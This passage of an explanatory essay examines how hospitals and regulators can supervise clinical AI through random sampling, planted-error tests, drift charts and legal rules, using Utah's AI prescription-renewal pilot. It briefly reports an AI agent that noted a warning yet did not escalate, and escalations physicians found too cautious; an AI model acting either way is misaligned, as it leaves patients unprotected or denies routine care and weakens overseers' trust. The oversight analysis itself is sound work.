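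At three minutes per check, the hospital would need three reviewers at the low end and eight at the high end, instead of 30. At the low end, about one request in ten would involve a real problem, compared with one in 100 before, and people search more carefully when they expect to find something. At the high end, about one in 29 would, and reviewers might soon dismiss the requests as they dismiss drug alerts.

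The pause can also harm the patient. Someone with a new clot in the lung needs treatment quickly, and a doctor with no kidney result might start with a drug that doesn't depend on the kidneys. The required field blocks the prescription whether or not the patient can wait a day. Software could take urgency into account, but only if its designers thought to include it.

Rules about when to doubt have the same limit. They can capture much of what clinicians have learned to worry about, and a renewal system that must ask about swollen lips will ask every time, which a tired or hurried doctor might not. But the radiologists in the ultrasound study slowed down for things nobody could have listed in advance.

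A second model that reads the whole situation might notice some of these things without a rule. In the escalation benchmark, Gemma's stated reasons included a warning that it didn't act on, so software that checked an agent's reasoning for concerns might turn some of those failures into requests for help. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't help when the model never noticed anything wrong.

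## Supervising the system instead of each case

The automatic checks that might cut a reviewer's 600 requests an hour to 53 would also let more than 500 actions an hour go through without human review. A hospital can still supervise those actions as a group by reading a random sample to estimate how often the system is wrong, and by tracking the system's behavior to notice changes. This protects future patients better than it protects the patient whose case went wrong, because the sample will probably miss that case or reach it too late.

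### Three thousand clean cases

If an AI makes a serious error in a share p of its cases and reviewers read n cases chosen at random, the chance that none of them contains a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that finds no serious error in 3,000 sampled cases can therefore be fairly sure that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, since a system with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

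To find the limit for any sample size, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives 95% confidence and applies only when the sample contains no serious errors. If reviewers find one, they need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000, and if they find two, about 6,300.

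In the earlier example of an AI that decides 10,000 cases a day, a 5% sample is 500 cases, so the hospital needs six days to collect 3,000. The AI decides 60,000 cases in that time. Even if the sample contains no serious errors, the 57,000 cases that nobody read could contain about 57. The five reviewers now have 4.8 minutes per case, compared with 14.4 seconds when they tried to check everything.

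The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error they read. If they recognize only a share s, the limit becomes 3/(ns).

| Share of serious errors that reviewers recognize | Limit after 3,000 clean cases | Cases needed to show 1 in 1,000 | Days at 500 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 60% | 1 in 600 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | 10,000 | 20 |
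| 13.6% | 1 in 136 | 22,000 | 44 |

The last row uses the share of clearly dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewers with nearly five minutes per case should do better, but they too would be looking for something that almost never appears.

The number of cases in a sample, not the percentage, determines whether it is large enough. A 5% sample is plenty for a system with 10,000 cases a day but far too small for one with 1,000 a month.

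### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic would eventually move to this kind of supervision. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Mello (2026), *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The list attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement includes atorvastatin for cholesterol, albuterol for asthma, citalopram for depression, birth control pills and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Doctronic kept injectable drugs off the list for safety, co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since dropped two drugs according to HealthDay, or one according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board.

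The system must pass a renewal request to a provider licensed in Utah if the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The agreement sets three phases of review, covering every renewal for 250 patients, then every renewal for 1,000 more, then a monthly sample. Press accounts describe these phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

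Doctronic was still in Phase One, and no sampling had started, when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot seven months after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce told the licensing board that under the state's rules, reaching 250 patients doesn't automatically move the company out of Phase One, because it must first demonstrate consistent safety.

Even a perfect record in the early phases would provide little evidence about rare harms. If there were no serious errors in 250 patients, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400. The 250 patients would also average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, so a clean result would provide almost no evidence about apixaban. If the final phase handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would take five years to reach 3,000 cases, but the agreement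 runs for twelve months.

### What Utah has found so far

In the first five months of data, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. When the reviewing physician asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

That procedure can only raise the AI's score. The second physician could approve a renewal that the first had stopped, but apparently nobody rechecked the 91% that the first had approved, which is where any missed errors would be. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about swollen lips, neither would have known.

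The figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. According to its slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests the AI's recommendations are within the range of ordinary practice, though physicians who approve too readily would also agree with each other.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported after about three months that it knew of no serious incidents. Physicians had authorized every renewal, so this result can't show how the AI would do alone. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

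The physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients waiting for a routine drug, but it would also change the system the physicians have been checking. The clean cases from before the change would no longer support the same limit on the error rate, so the count would have to start again, at least for the kinds of cases the change affects.

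Later agreements in Utah set numerical targets. Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would have missed both targets. Doctronic's own agreement lists matching physicians' decisions as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

Holland & Knight reports that Nolla, which prescribes acne creams, needs 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are reasons a patient must not get the drug without a physician. The second condition is the better test, because a reviewer who approves everything would help a company meet an agreement target. But hard stops may be rare. If 10 of the first 100 patients had one and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

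HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews. That removes one weakness of the Doctronic data, where Doctronic's own physicians graded its product. The state's capacity may become the next limit, since the state is asking the board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

### Watching for drift

A sample of past cases gives only a past error rate, so a hospital has to compare one period with the next to notice drift. It can track the inputs (patients' ages, the mix of drugs, how often a laboratory result is missing) and the outputs (how often the AI renews, escalates or raises an alarm) without waiting to learn whether patients were harmed.

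Suppose an AI usually recommends renewal in 72% of 1,000 requests a month. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 1.4 percentage points, since √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) is 0.014. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the share moves more than three times that far from its usual value, which here means below about 68% or above about 76%. If it jumped to 80%, somebody would need to find out whether the patients, the software or the company's settings had changed.

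The same chart could fail to show a dangerous fault. If an update stopped the AI from reacting to swollen lips, and one patient in 500 reported them, the share of renewals would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Running test cases with swollen lips through the system after every update would reveal that fault sooner.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% when Covid-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. The alert count showed that something had changed, but not whether the extra alerts were false alarms or due to sicker patients.

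Slower drift may not show up in the area under the curve, the usual measure of accuracy. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed seven models for nine years in US veterans' hospitals. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well, but increasingly overstated that risk. A hospital that tracked only the area under the curve would have missed the problem, while a doctor who acted whenever the predicted risk passed 20% would have treated more and more patients who didn't need it.

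Hospitals may be doing little of this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of clinical AI deployments in which none of 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. The headline is stronger than this finding supports, because published studies often focus on building and testing a tool, and some of these hospitals may have had oversight that the papers left out. Still, the 12 studies describe no arrangement that another hospital could copy.

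### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers can't count the errors they missed, but the hospital can estimate s by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used a similar method in a breast-screening study, in which radiologists missed 30% of the cancers slipped into their normal work.

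If a hospital planted ten errors a day among its 500 sampled cases, it would have planted 100 after ten days. If reviewers caught 60 of them, s would be about 60%, give or take ten points, which would be accurate enough to choose a row in the table.

Planted errors might also help reviewers stay alert, though probably more if they are concentrated in short practice sessions than scattered among real cases. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's group tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short retraining sessions with frequent targets and feedback on each answer worked. Afterward, people kept searching well for a while when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Ten planted errors in 500 cases would make errors only 2% of what reviewers see, so a hospital might do better to start each shift with a few minutes of practice in which half of the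 cases are wrong. The volunteers were searching images, so the effect on someone reading prescriptions is a guess.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If staff plant only doses that are ten times too high, reviewers will catch nearly all of them, s will look close to 100%, and the hospital will believe its AI is safer than it is. The hospital also needs a reliable way to remove each planted prescription before a pharmacist fills it.

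### Limits on workload and practice without AI

US rules already limit how many cases some reviewers can take. A person who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer may read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and the laboratory may not treat 100 as a target. Congress tightened the law in 1988, after newspapers reported that people in some laboratories were reading slides much too fast. The limit works out to 4.8 minutes per slide, the same as for the 500 sampled cases above. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the smears that their staff read as negative, including some from high-risk patients.

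There is little evidence for any particular cap on reviewers' caseloads. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure made pathologists' errors larger when they followed wrong AI advice. But a trial in breast screening suggests that fatigue is less of a problem than one might expect. In England's program, two readers normally go through each batch of mammograms in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the same women. The trial, which covered about 1.2 million women, changed the order for one reader, and the readers found no more cancers (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016). The case for a cap is strongest when reviewers have no time to open the file.

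Hospitals could also set a minimum amount of work that reviewers do without AI, to protect the skills they need. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

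If clinicians are similar, a session without AI should include working out the diagnosis, not only looking at the images. The hospital could also use these sessions to measure how often its clinicians are currently wrong without AI, which it needs to know to judge whether the AI helps. No one seems to have established how many sessions a clinician needs, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether clinicians lose skill at all.

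### The argument over delegation

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, clears or authorizes it. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *The Clinician's Veto* that the bill would permit prescribing with no clinician involved. They surveyed 136 US prescribers about the idea. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

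Support for AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% when patients had no complex conditions, the category closest to Utah's pilot, and 14% when patients were medically complex.

About two thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe unless it stopped and sent the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. They rated a system with this mechanism as safer than one without it if the system's confidence matched its accuracy, but as less safe if its confidence was badly calibrated. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the threshold.

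The respondents came mostly from one university hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues expect some negative bias because the topic is polarizing. The survey measures what prescribers would accept, not how many errors any arrangement prevents.

LaRocco and colleagues want three safeguards. The first is the confidence threshold. The second is a display that changes with the reason for the AI's uncertainty. If the evidence supports several treatments about equally, the clinician should see the options. If the AI has seen too few similar patients, it should make no recommendation, so that a guess doesn't sway the clinician. The prescribers only partly agreed. In the first situation, 71% wanted to see the options. In the second, only 46.9% wanted no recommendation, and 36.9% still wanted the options. The third safeguard is a record of the reasoning behind each decision, so that someone can audit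 it and work out who was responsible.

They argue that these safeguards would remove most of what people mean by autonomy. An AI that stops when unsure, involves clinicians and shows its reasoning would look more like a closely supervised decision-support tool than an independent prescriber. They consider this a good result because it shows how little autonomy is safe to grant.

Jia and colleagues doubt that reviewing every output helps, and would instead let AI decide the cases where it is reliable. Doctronic's founders make a similar argument for their product. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI does more checks than a typical physician visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", Becker's Hospital Review reports. The company cited 500 urgent care cases in which its AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99.2% of the time. That figure measures agreement with physicians on a different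 task and does not count patients harmed.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since both would let AI act only when it has good reason to be confident. They differ on how many cases that would leave for it to decide. Doctronic's system could satisfy the first safeguard and still decide most cases by itself if nobody read the requests it kept. A record of its reasoning wouldn't change that unless somebody read it. So the safeguards don't turn every autonomous system back into decision support.

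When Qiu and colleagues required 98% accuracy on the cases their model kept, clinicians usually ended up reviewing every case in the test. LaRocco and colleagues are probably right about new prescriptions for complicated patients, where few cases would pass a strict threshold, but wrong about the easiest screening mammograms.

Prescription renewals are harder to classify. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the state that a renewal may require judgment about whether the patient's condition has changed, a laboratory test is overdue, or a newly added drug interacts with the old one. ACP made a similar point. An AI with the necessary information can check some of these more consistently than a hurried doctor. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and the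 state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. Those requirements may matter more to patients than the size of the monthly sample, because reviewers can't notice a missed kidney test if they don't have the record either.

### What the rules ask for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Apart from a special rule for biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output, so reviewing only a sample of outputs could satisfy it in some settings.

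These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen offer a more practical test, with four conditions for meaningful oversight. Duke Health describes the conditions as a framework that covers a system from the decision to buy it until the hospital retires it. The table compares them with Article 14 and the Doctronic agreement.

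| Condition | Article 14 | Doctronic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | People must be able to understand its abilities and limits | Physicians receive training in the program |
| Time to assess its output | Not mentioned | Sets how many cases to review, but no time per case |
| Authority to challenge it | People must be able to override the output | Physicians can refuse a renewal, but they work with the company |
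| Practical ability to intervene | People must be able to stop the system | Before the drug is issued in Phase One, afterward in later phases |

Of the four conditions, Article 14 leaves out only time, although a separate article requires organizations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the "necessary support". Time is also the easiest condition to check, because an inspector can divide the reviewers' hours by the number of cases.

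US federal rules depend on whether a professional can check the software's reasoning. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA interpreted that exemption more broadly, for example for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. LaRocco and colleagues say the guidance leaves autonomous agents under FDA regulation, and that the agency has cleared no autonomous prescribing service.

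The exemption depends on whether the professional can review the basis for the software's suggestions, even if she never does. The software stays outside device regulation when a doctor accepts every suggestion in two seconds, as long as the explanation is there to read. An AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor has no professional who could review the basis, so it would seem to need clearance.

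Utah can waive only its own rules. Mello explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract, and Holland & Knight notes that federal law still applies to the newer pilots. But the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review reported that the agency said in January that the matter was outside its regulatory purview. For now, the system's main supervision is the state's monthly reports, its independent review and its power to end the agreement at any time.
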